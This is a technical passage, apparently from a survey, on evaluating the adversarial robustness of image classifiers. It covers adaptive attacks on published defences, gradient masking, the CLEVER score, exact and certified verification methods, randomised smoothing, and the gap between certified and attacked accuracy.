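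Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged and otherwise makes it jump, so the encoding has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This gradient is slightly wrong, but the upper bound is still valid because an image counts only if the real network misclassifies it.

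For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The table compares the robust accuracies that the defenders reported with those under the new attacks.

| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Reported | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Jumps | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches or after dropping pixels | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
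| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more typical ones | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the encoding left about 50% accuracy under attack, so adding the encoding in the second row made the network less robust. The network had trained on examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, and it never learned to resist a stronger one. A failed search can therefore produce a less robust network when it is used in training, as well as a measured distance that is too large.

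The partial success was against Defense-GAN, on MNIST, where the attack worked on 45% of the images.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. By 2020, almost every paper on a new defence included one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques.

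Some of the original attacks had simply stopped too early. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48% at ε = 0.01. The evaluation had used ten steps of size ε/10. Tramèr and colleagues changed one thing after another:

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
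| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that follows the boundary inwards | 5% |
| Repeating the second attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so it had converged at 10%. But it had missed an adversarial example for every remaining image, and finding these required restarts and a different kind of attack.

Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau doesn't predict the loss on the next. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random perturbations reveals the overall slope. An attack using this average reduced the adversarially trained version's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.0% to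 0.16%. For a test that didn't need the defence's gradients, the defenders had relied on transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples on a separate network. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

In a third case, the defenders compressed MNIST images before classifying them and reported over 75% accuracy when an attacker could change 55 pixels, which would put the median L0 distance above 55. But they had made their adversarial examples for the unprotected classifier and then compressed them, so they never searched for the protected classifier's boundary. An attack on the full system, including the compression, found a median distance of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network.

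### CLEVER and the estimated lower bound

All of these errors come from treating an upper bound as the distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this with CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower bound without running an attack. It uses the Lipschitz bound from the section on training, the logit margin divided by K. Here K is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within a distance R of x. Because K only limits the slope in that region, the bound can't exceed R.

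On the ellipse, the margin at (1.2, 0) is 0.64, and the gradient's length never exceeds 2.094 within a distance of 1 of that point. Therefore, d(x) is at least 0.64/2.094 ≈ 0.306. The true distance is 0.721.

Now suppose we know the gradient only at three random points, (1.2, 0.1), (1.5, 0) and (1.4, 0.2), where its lengths are 0.63, 0.75 and 0.81. Dividing by the largest gives a "bound" of 0.79, which is above the true distance. The largest slope in a sample can't exceed the true maximum, so the bound computed from it is never smaller than the proved bound and may be larger than d(x). A few hundred more points would fix this in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions the steepest places can occupy so little of the region that no feasible sample reaches them.

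CLEVER is meant to correct for this by extrapolation. It takes 500 batches of 1,024 random points, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 values. It uses the estimated upper end as K. Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and for nearly all images the test did not reject it. But a steep area that no sample reached does not affect the 500 values, so a good fit can't rule one out.

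*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that CLEVER, which only estimates a bound on the distance, can return a score that is too large. Its example rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters a fragile network. The output is then flat almost everywhere, so CLEVER measures slopes of zero and returns its maximum score, although rounding hardly moves the boundary. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. With one input number and ramps covering a ten-millionth of its range, there is about a 95% chance that all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples miss the ramps. Goodfellow adds that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can flatten a function in the same way without warning.

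Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the CLEVER score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Weng and colleagues compute it from the logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and handle rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). On an ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without input transformation, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so gradient masking did not inflate it.

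The reply deals with rounding that the user knows about, but not with silent failures, since a function with steep ramps has ordinary gradients and gives the user no reason to apply BPDA. Even with BPDA, the score uses slopes of the network behind the rounding step. The full classifier has jumps, so no finite K exists for it and the theorem gives no bound. Weng and colleagues describe a second-order version that also samples the curvature. On the ellipse, where the curvature is the same everywhere, its formula gives a proven bound of 0.554, much better than 0.306. In a deep network the curvature varies, and sampling it leaves the same gap.

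The original experiments contain counterexamples that don't involve masking. For Inception-v3, the L2 score exceeded the size of a successful Carlini–Wagner perturbation on 25% of images when the target was the least likely class. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. For a simple CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up class as target, the average score was more than twice the average successful perturbation (0.599 versus 0.262). In L-infinity, no score for the three ImageNet networks exceeded the size of a successful perturbation, but this only means that the attacks found no counterexample.

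CLEVER may still be useful for comparing networks. Distilling a CIFAR-10 network raised its CLEVER score from 0.072 to 0.130 and its Carlini–Wagner distance from 0.195 to 0.285. The 46% increase in the Carlini–Wagner distance is close to the increase found with the Boundary Attack, which makes it more likely that distillation did move the CIFAR-10 boundary slightly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant. That description is accurate as long as the estimate isn't treated as a guarantee.

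### When a label-only attack is a good check

A label-only attack is most useful when the labels are stable but the gradients may be unreliable, as with defensive distillation. If it finds a smaller distance than a gradient attack does on the same images, the gradient attack overestimated the distance, but a larger distance may only mean that the label-only attack ran out of queries.

Defences that answer randomly can also make the measured distance too large. The defence ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, and its designers reported that it resisted a label-only attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that label-only attacks work poorly against random defences. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random masks worked better, lowering the robust accuracy of one version of ME-Net from 35% to 15%. Randomness can also make an attack appear to succeed when it has not,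 since another defence gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time even for an unchanged image.

When the boundary has separate pieces, the measured distance can depend on where the attack starts. Suppose the ellipse contains a small island of wrong labels, a disc of radius 0.05 centred on (1.2, 0.3). The true distance from (1.2, 0) is then 0.25. Bisection from (1.2, 2) runs along a line through the island, but it tests heights of 1, 0.5, 0.75 and so on, and ends at 0.8. An attack that then follows the edge of the ellipse in small steps ends at about 0.721. A gradient attack also misses the island if the island doesn't affect the slope at (1.2, 0), so both methods can return the same distance, nearly three times too large. Starting from many places helps in two dimensions, where about 5% of directions from (1.2, 0) hit the island. In 3,072 dimensions, practically no directions would hit a ball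 of the same size at the same distance.

### Signs that a search has failed

Some results would be impossible if the search were perfect, so anyone who sees them knows that the measured distances are too large. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients beats one with gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
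- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

Results in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Adversarial examples made on another network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the gradient attack on the defended network itself lowered it only to 80%.

The third sign can sometimes be checked with arithmetic. A defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of almost 40% at an L-infinity perturbation size of 0.5. With pixels between 0 and 1, a perturbation of that size can turn any image into the same plain grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so if there are ten equally common classes, at most a tenth of the images can stay correctly classified. The defenders had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking,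 but accuracy should have fallen much further. It stayed too high because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradient numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the chain and strengthened the attack, which reduced accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

Other signs are less conclusive but easy to look for. If adding steps or restarts keeps reducing the distances, the search has not finished. An adaptive attack that does hardly better than one that ignores the defence is probably badly adapted. A large gap between the success rates with two loss functions is also suspicious. For one defence, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit margin, when a gap of a few percentage points would be normal. The attack code had left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient.

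A measured distance can be too large even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although it misses gradient masking in some defences that add random noise. An attack can also fail for reasons other than masking. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the designers of one defence, which uses adversarially trained detectors, had done everything right, but the attack's loss rewarded fooling any detector, when only the detector for the predicted class mattered. With a corrected loss, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

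*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and looks for a metric that could detect it without a custom attack. Such a metric could show which networks need closer testing, but a low value of the metric would not bound the distance to the decision boundary.

Recent work makes some of these checks more routine. Scionis and colleagues observe that AutoAttack does not show how close its result is to the best other attacks could achieve, so a strong defence and a weak attack can look the same. Their nested ensembles let a user see whether the distances keep falling as the number of queries rises from 4,000 to 12,000. In a 2026 experiment by Shirian and colleagues, an extra limit on the perturbation raised an attack's success rate, which is a variant of the fifth sign that works at a fixed ε.

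Neither check replaces an attack designed for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can, because the thirteen defences failed for different reasons and no single strategy would have broken them all.

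## Exact distances and certified lower bounds

An attack designed for a particular defence still gives only an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance d(x). A lower bound of r requires a proof that no perturbation smaller than r changes the classifier's answer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) calls this certified robustness and notes that it holds under the assumptions of the proof method. One common assumption is that the computer's arithmetic is exact.

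A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. As Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, a complete verifier with enough time always finds either a proof or an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier is faster but may fail to prove that a safe input is safe.

### Solving a ReLU network case by case

A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off. One can therefore solve each such region separately and keep the smallest distance. Take a network with one input number, two hidden units and the score difference

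m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 1).

At x = 0.5, the score difference is 1.5 and the label is right. There are three cases:

- If x is below 0, both units are off and m is 1, so there is no boundary.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on and m = 1 + x, which is positive throughout.
- If x is above 1, both units are on and m = 4 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 2.

The distance is therefore exactly 1.5. DeepFool moves in the wrong direction because the score difference decreases to the left near 0.5. It steps to x = −1, where m is 1 and the gradient is zero, so it cannot compute another step.

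With k hidden units there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so a practical solver has to rule out most of them without looking at each. Tjeng and colleagues turn the whole problem into a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(z), and z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The unit gets a variable a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

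y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies these constraints for every unit and gives a wrong class the highest score. For L1 and L-infinity, the problem is linear except that each a must be 0 or 1, while L2 makes the objective quadratic.

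The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on d(x). If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two smaller problems, one with that a set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. It can drop either problem once that problem's lower bound exceeds the distance of an adversarial example it has already found.

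A unit needs no variable a if its input has the same sign under every allowed perturbation. The number of units that can switch therefore affects solving time more than the size of the network does. One MNIST network in Tjeng and colleagues' tests had 48,064 ReLUs, but on average 312 could switch when the perturbation was at most 0.1 in L-infinity, and the solver took 46 seconds per image. Another network had 500 ReLUs, of which 298 could switch. The solver took 312 seconds per image on that network and often ran out of time.

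Some verifiers only determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input. Bisection can then be used to find the minimal distance. Each proof that no adversarial example exists raises the lower bound, and each adversarial example found lowers the upper bound, until the two nearly meet. If the verifier runs out of time, both bounds still hold, but the gap between them is wider.

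### How far attacks overshoot

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used exact distances to check the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their MNIST network had 72 hidden units in three layers and was 97% accurate. They ran 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong classes on each of ten images. Each search started from the attack's result and used bisection with Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, until the bounds on the distance were within 0.001 of each other. The table covers only the searches that finished.

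| Training | Norm | Finished, of 90 | Mean attack distance | Mean true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L-infinity | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Standard | L1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | L-infinity | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack was fairly accurate on average, apart from the second row, which is based on only six searches. Individual errors could be much larger: in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, which was therefore 43% to 67% too large. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, and starting it from random points nearby hardly helped. A small step towards the nearest adversarial example fixed the search, but an attacker doesn't know that direction.

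These are distances to a chosen class, and d(x) is the smallest of the nine. Taking the smallest doesn't necessarily remove the error, because the attack tended to overestimate the distances to several classes at once. For one image of a 9, the true distances were 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the class.

The averages may also understate the attack's error. For the standard network in L-infinity, the mean attack distance was 0.042 in the searches that finished and 0.063 across all 90. Reluplex therefore solved mainly the cases with a nearby boundary, and the attack's error on the rest is unknown.

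Carlini and colleagues also showed that adversarial training increased the true distance to the boundary on average. In the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, the mean true distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, but the true distance shrank in seven of them, by an average of 12.8%. The attack's mean distance rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18, so its errors hardly affected the comparison.

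Reluplex finished far more often on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this network relied less on switching units, but when they counted the units that switched between each image and its adversarial example, they found no significant difference between the networks. Tjeng and colleagues' results suggest instead counting the units that could switch anywhere within the allowed perturbation. Tjeng and colleagues believe that robust training makes more units stable, meaning that they cannot switch within that range.

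Tjeng and colleagues worked with larger networks and measured robust accuracy at a fixed ε. The table shows four MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs and trained to be easy to certify at the ε in its row. For every test image, the solver determined whether the network was robust at that ε.

| ε in L-infinity | Robust accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Share proved by an earlier certificate |
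|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed an adversarial example for nearly one image in ten. Most of these images had a true distance only slightly below ε. For such an image, few allowed perturbations cause a misclassification, so few starting points lead PGD to one. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore appear robust when tested with PGD if training left many images with distances just under ε.

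In every row, the true value is closer to the attack's result than to the certificate's. When an attack and a certificate disagree about a network like these, most of the uncertain images are probably safe. That may not hold for a network that masks its gradients, where the attack can be wrong about almost every image.

### Dividing the logit margin by a Lipschitz constant

Exact solvers are too slow for most networks, so researchers also use faster methods that prove a lower bound on the distance. The simplest, the Lipschitz bound from the section on training, divides the logit margin by the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.

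For the ellipse g(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂² from the earlier sections, the margin at (1.2, 0) is 0.64. The shortest path from this point to the boundary stays inside the ellipse, where the slope of g never exceeds 2, so the distance is at least 0.64/2 = 0.32. The bound uses a local Lipschitz constant because g gets steeper without limit farther from the center and has no global one. The true distance is 0.721, and DeepFool with bisection gives 0.8.

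The bound of 0.32 is low because it assumes the slope stays at its maximum of 2 all the way to the boundary. The slope reaches 2 only at the top and bottom of the ellipse, about 1.56 from the starting point. Within 0.525 of the starting point, the slope never exceeds about 1.22, so the margin can't fall to zero there and the bound rises to 0.525.

The steepest slope in a region is hard to find for a deep network, so the usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. In the small ReLU network above, m never changes faster than 2 per unit, which gives a bound of 1.5/2 = 0.75. Using the product, √2 × √10 ≈ 4.47, lowers the bound to 0.34. The error can grow with every layer, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* calls the resulting bounds on standard pretrained networks "vacuous".

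The same paper uses the bound in reverse, to detect attacks. A small perturbation can't move an input far past the boundary, so a successful adversarial example must have a small logit margin, and a classifier can refuse to classify such inputs. But many ordinary inputs have small margins too. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, one version of the detector refused 93.6% of unperturbed images at an L2 perturbation size of 0.5. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%. A guarantee of detection can be useful, but it doesn't establish how large d(x) is.

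### Propagating bounds through the layers

Another kind of proof, interval bound propagation, follows a whole range of inputs through the network. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each input entry can take. For each unit in the next layer, it calculates the lowest possible value by combining positive weights with the lowest inputs and negative weights with the highest ones. It swaps these pairings to calculate the highest value. If the correct class's lowest possible final score exceeds every other class's highest, no perturbation in the range can change the label.

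In the small ReLU network, perturbing x = 0.5 by up to 0.8 gives inputs between −0.3 and 1.3. The first hidden unit then lies between 0 and 1.3 and the second between 0 and 0.3. The score difference is at least 1 + 0 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1, so the label can't change. For perturbations of up to 1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't rule out a label change. Interval bounds can certify distances up to 0.83, although the true distance is 1.5.

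The calculation loses distance because it treats the two units as independent. The first unit is lowest when x is low and the second is highest when x is high, but the calculation assumes that both happen at once. Each additional layer adds more of these impossible combinations, so the intervals tend to become too wide in deep networks.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. It replaces each ReLU that might switch with the smallest convex region that contains its graph, a triangle. This is what the mixed-integer program becomes when every a can be a fraction. In this example it gives the exact distance:

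| Method | Certified distance from x = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, product of the layers | 0.34 |
| Lipschitz bound, steepest slope | 0.75 |
| Interval bounds | 0.83 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 |
| Solving every case | 1.5 |

Tjeng and colleagues compared several fast certificates with exact distances on two ordinarily trained MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. In L-infinity, the best certified distance was on average less than half the true distance, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. On a network of similar size, the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was only about 12% off. The attack therefore gave a much better estimate on small, ordinarily trained networks, but unlike a certificate, it does not rule out adversarial examples closer than the distance it reports.

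Training can make a network easier to certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare certified and adversarial training by how each estimates the worst loss within ε. Adversarial training reduces the loss found by an attack, which may be lower than the worst loss. Certified training uses interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the worst loss and reduces that instead. If the upper bound is low enough, it proves that the label can't change.

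Training with tighter linear relaxations consistently produces worse networks than training with loose intervals. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. However, training on intervals alone restricts the network so much that its ordinary accuracy falls.

The best current methods combine an adversarial loss with an interval loss. Melis and colleagues' version, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network adversarially. The network to be certified then learns to match the teacher's outputs on perturbed images while keeping its interval bounds tight. In the same set-up, this certified up to 5.4 percentage points more images than a method that copied the teacher's internal features. The combined loss is no longer guaranteed to overestimate the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to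 check the finished network.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size or design, because it certifies a different classifier built from the network. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and answers with the most common label. Cohen and colleagues derived its certified L2 radius in 2019. If a noisy copy gets the correct label with probability p above ½, the radius is

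r = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input entry. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst-case arrangement of the network's wrong labels. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, so some noisy copies land where the network gives the wrong label. For a given p, the probability of a correct label falls fastest when a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the correct labels from the wrong ones. That boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for the noise to stay on the correct side with probability p. After the shift, the probability of a correct label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other arrangement with the same p gives a probability at least this high.

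This radius applies to the smoothed classifier and can be larger than the original network's d(x). The ellipse in the previous section contains a small island of wrong labels, 0.25 from (1.2, 0). With σ = 0.5, about 79.9% of noisy copies of (1.2, 0) get the correct label, which gives a certified radius of 0.42. The original classifier has an adversarial example at distance 0.25, but the certificate is still correct because so few noisy copies land on the island that it hardly affects the vote. The certificate therefore covers only systems that classify by this vote, not those that use the original network alone.

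The certificate also holds only with a stated probability, because p must be estimated from a sample. Suppose 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the correct label. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that p is at least about 0.976, which reduces the certified radius from 1.16, the value for p = 0.99, to 0.99. Among 10,000 images certified at this confidence, up to ten certificates could be expected to rest on an overestimate of p.

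Sampling also limits how large a radius can be. At 99.9% confidence, 100,000 correct answers in a row prove only that p is at least 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but lowers p. On the ellipse without the island, σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.43 at (1.2, 0), while σ = 0.25 gives 0.63. With σ = 0.1, the classifier labels practically every noisy copy correctly, but 100,000 copies would certify a radius of only 0.38.

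Each answer takes hundreds to thousands of runs of the network, which rules out many real-time uses. The guarantee is also for L2 distance. Dividing the radius by √n, where n is the number of input values, gives a guarantee for L-infinity. An L2 radius of 1.16 becomes about 5/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1/255 for a 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet image.

### Bounding the error of an estimate

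Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to get a lower bound from the attack itself. They follow the gradient at x in a straight line and call the distance to the first boundary crossing t. This t is an upper bound on d(x), and they prove that near the boundary it can't be much too large:

t/ρ < d(x) ≤ t, if x is less than σ from the boundary.

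In this formula, σ is a distance, not a noise level. The factor ρ can be any number above √2 and up to 2, and a smaller ρ generally comes with a smaller σ. Brau and colleagues recommend ρ ≈ 1.461. For the point (1.2, 0) in the ellipse example, t is 0.8, so t/ρ is 0.8/1.461 ≈ 0.548, which is below the true distance of 0.721.

The rule fails closer to the centre. At (0.1, 0), the gradient still points along the axis, and the boundary is 1.9 away in that direction. Dividing 1.9 by 1.461 gives 1.30, but the nearest boundary point is only 0.998 away. The rule fails because (0.1, 0) is too far from the boundary for the gradient to lead roughly to the nearest part of it.

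The proof requires a smooth score function, a boundary of limited extent and a gradient that is never zero on the boundary. ReLU networks aren't smooth. Brau and colleagues argue that in practice one can treat such a network as a rounded version of a smooth function, but they don't check this assumption about the network.

Finding σ is the larger problem. Their formula for a safe value uses the smallest gradient and the largest curvature of the score anywhere near the boundary. For the ellipse, it gives σ below 0.07. A point not within σ of the boundary is at least σ away from it, so the rule certifies the smaller of σ and t/ρ for every point. At (1.2, 0), the certified distance is therefore less than 0.07, while the Lipschitz bound gives 0.32.

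Brau and colleagues can't calculate σ for deep networks, so they estimate it from test images as the smallest distance at which t was more than ρ times the true distance. For ρ ≈ 1.461, the estimates were 0.59 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10, where the average distances to the decision boundary were 1.33 and 0.49. Even if these estimates were right, most images could be certified only up to a small part of their distance.

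The estimated σ may also be too large. The "ground-truth" distances behind it come from a slow attack similar to Carlini and Wagner's, so they are upper bounds and can make t look more accurate than it is. The sample may also have missed the images where t is least accurate. When Brau and colleagues ran four attacks on images that should have been covered, one image from Fashion-MNIST and one from CIFAR-10 had an adversarial example below the supposed lower bound. The theorem is sound, but it gives no guarantee when σ is estimated.

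### Pairing attacks with weak certificates

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, reported an upper and a lower estimate of the distance for each image. They ran two attacks and took the smaller distance as the upper estimate. They used CLEVER for the lower estimate, although the previous section showed that this sampled score can be too high. They tested three networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including one network that Ding and colleagues had trained with MMA.

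| Network | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Trained with random noise and other changes | L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Trained with random noise and other changes | L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| MMA | L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

The last column counts only scores that are definitely invalid, because no lower bound can exceed the size of a successful perturbation. The true share of invalid scores could be higher, since a score can lie above d(x) but below the attack's distance. In the third row, even the average "lower bound" is above the average upper bound.

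Siedel and colleagues suggest that training with random noise may have distorted CLEVER's estimates, perhaps by smoothing the score at random points like those CLEVER samples. More samples reduced the errors, but with the largest setting, the 500 images took 18 to 33 hours per network in L2.

In the fourth row, the mean score is less than a quarter of the mean attack distance. So even where CLEVER made the fewest errors, it left a wide range of possible distances. Siedel and colleagues conclude that a reliable lower bound needs a verification method with a real guarantee.

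### Certified accuracy and verifier scale in 2025 and 2026

Most papers on certification report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof shows that the network classifies the image correctly under every perturbation up to ε. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that researchers usually check certified accuracy with a complete verifier after training. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

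Current verifiers combine the methods above, using linear relaxation to get quick bounds and splitting cases only where those bounds are too loose. Their developers compare them every year in the VNN-COMP competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The teams had to choose their settings before they saw the final test problems, and all tools ran on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the next round, which again compared speed and scalability.

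Whether a verifier can handle a network depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues' solver settled all but 0.31% of the test images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. That network had been trained for certification, and on average fewer than 2% of its units could switch between active and inactive. Croce and Hein describe the same approach as computationally prohibitive for large, normally trained networks. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still described adversarially trained networks as hard to verify.

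Lipschitz networks such as LipNeXt can be much larger, because their certificate needs only the logit margin and a constant known from the design. Randomised smoothing also scales to large networks, but it requires running the network many times per image.

Certified accuracy for L2 perturbations is still low at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) raised it at a radius of 2 from 8.5% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is better than it may sound, because most networks may have few images that could be certified at that radius. On Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, an attack found adversarial examples within that distance for 97 of 100 images.

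In an ImageNet comparison by *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), the highest certified accuracies come from methods that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The paper's own method certifies fewer images but is 9 to 12 times faster.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

The next table compares the two bounds on the same networks, all in L-infinity. The first four rows are from Tjeng and colleagues. Their attacked accuracy counts every adversarial example the solver found. The last row is from *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025).

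| Network and training | ε | Unperturbed | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| MNIST, trained for a different certificate | 0.1 | 95.82% | 85.64% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with linear relaxation | 2/255 | 60.86% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, trained with linear relaxation | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.71% | 22.40% |
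| CIFAR-10, trained with interval bounds | 2/255 | 61.47% | 51.78% | 49.50% |

Certified training keeps the gap on CIFAR-10 to at most 2.3 percentage points, but these networks misclassify many unperturbed images, and the fourth network gets only 27% right. Newer methods do better, and *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* reports that two of them beat the interval training in the last row. The paper's own method is more accurate on unperturbed images than the certified methods it is compared with, which suggests that part of the lost accuracy comes from training on loose bounds.

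A large gap can reflect the verifier more than the network. In the second row, 16% of the images are neither broken nor certified. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of this network's first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, then rescaled the rest. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while attacked accuracy fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. If the boundary had moved away from many more images, attacked accuracy would not have fallen. Certified accuracy rose because the simpler network was easier to verify, with far fewer searches running out of time.

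Some published gaps don't measure this uncertainty. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found attacked robustness up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy, but it measured attacked robustness only on inputs that the classifier got right and certified accuracy on all inputs. If a classifier were right on 80% of inputs and every one of those had a certificate, this comparison would still show a gap of 20 points.

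The paper attributes its gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input, which makes the estimate of p cautious. This is plausible, because even 200 correct answers would show only that p is at least 0.966 at 99.9% confidence. However, the attacks came from a separate model, and such transfer attacks often miss adversarial examples. A stronger attack might narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound.

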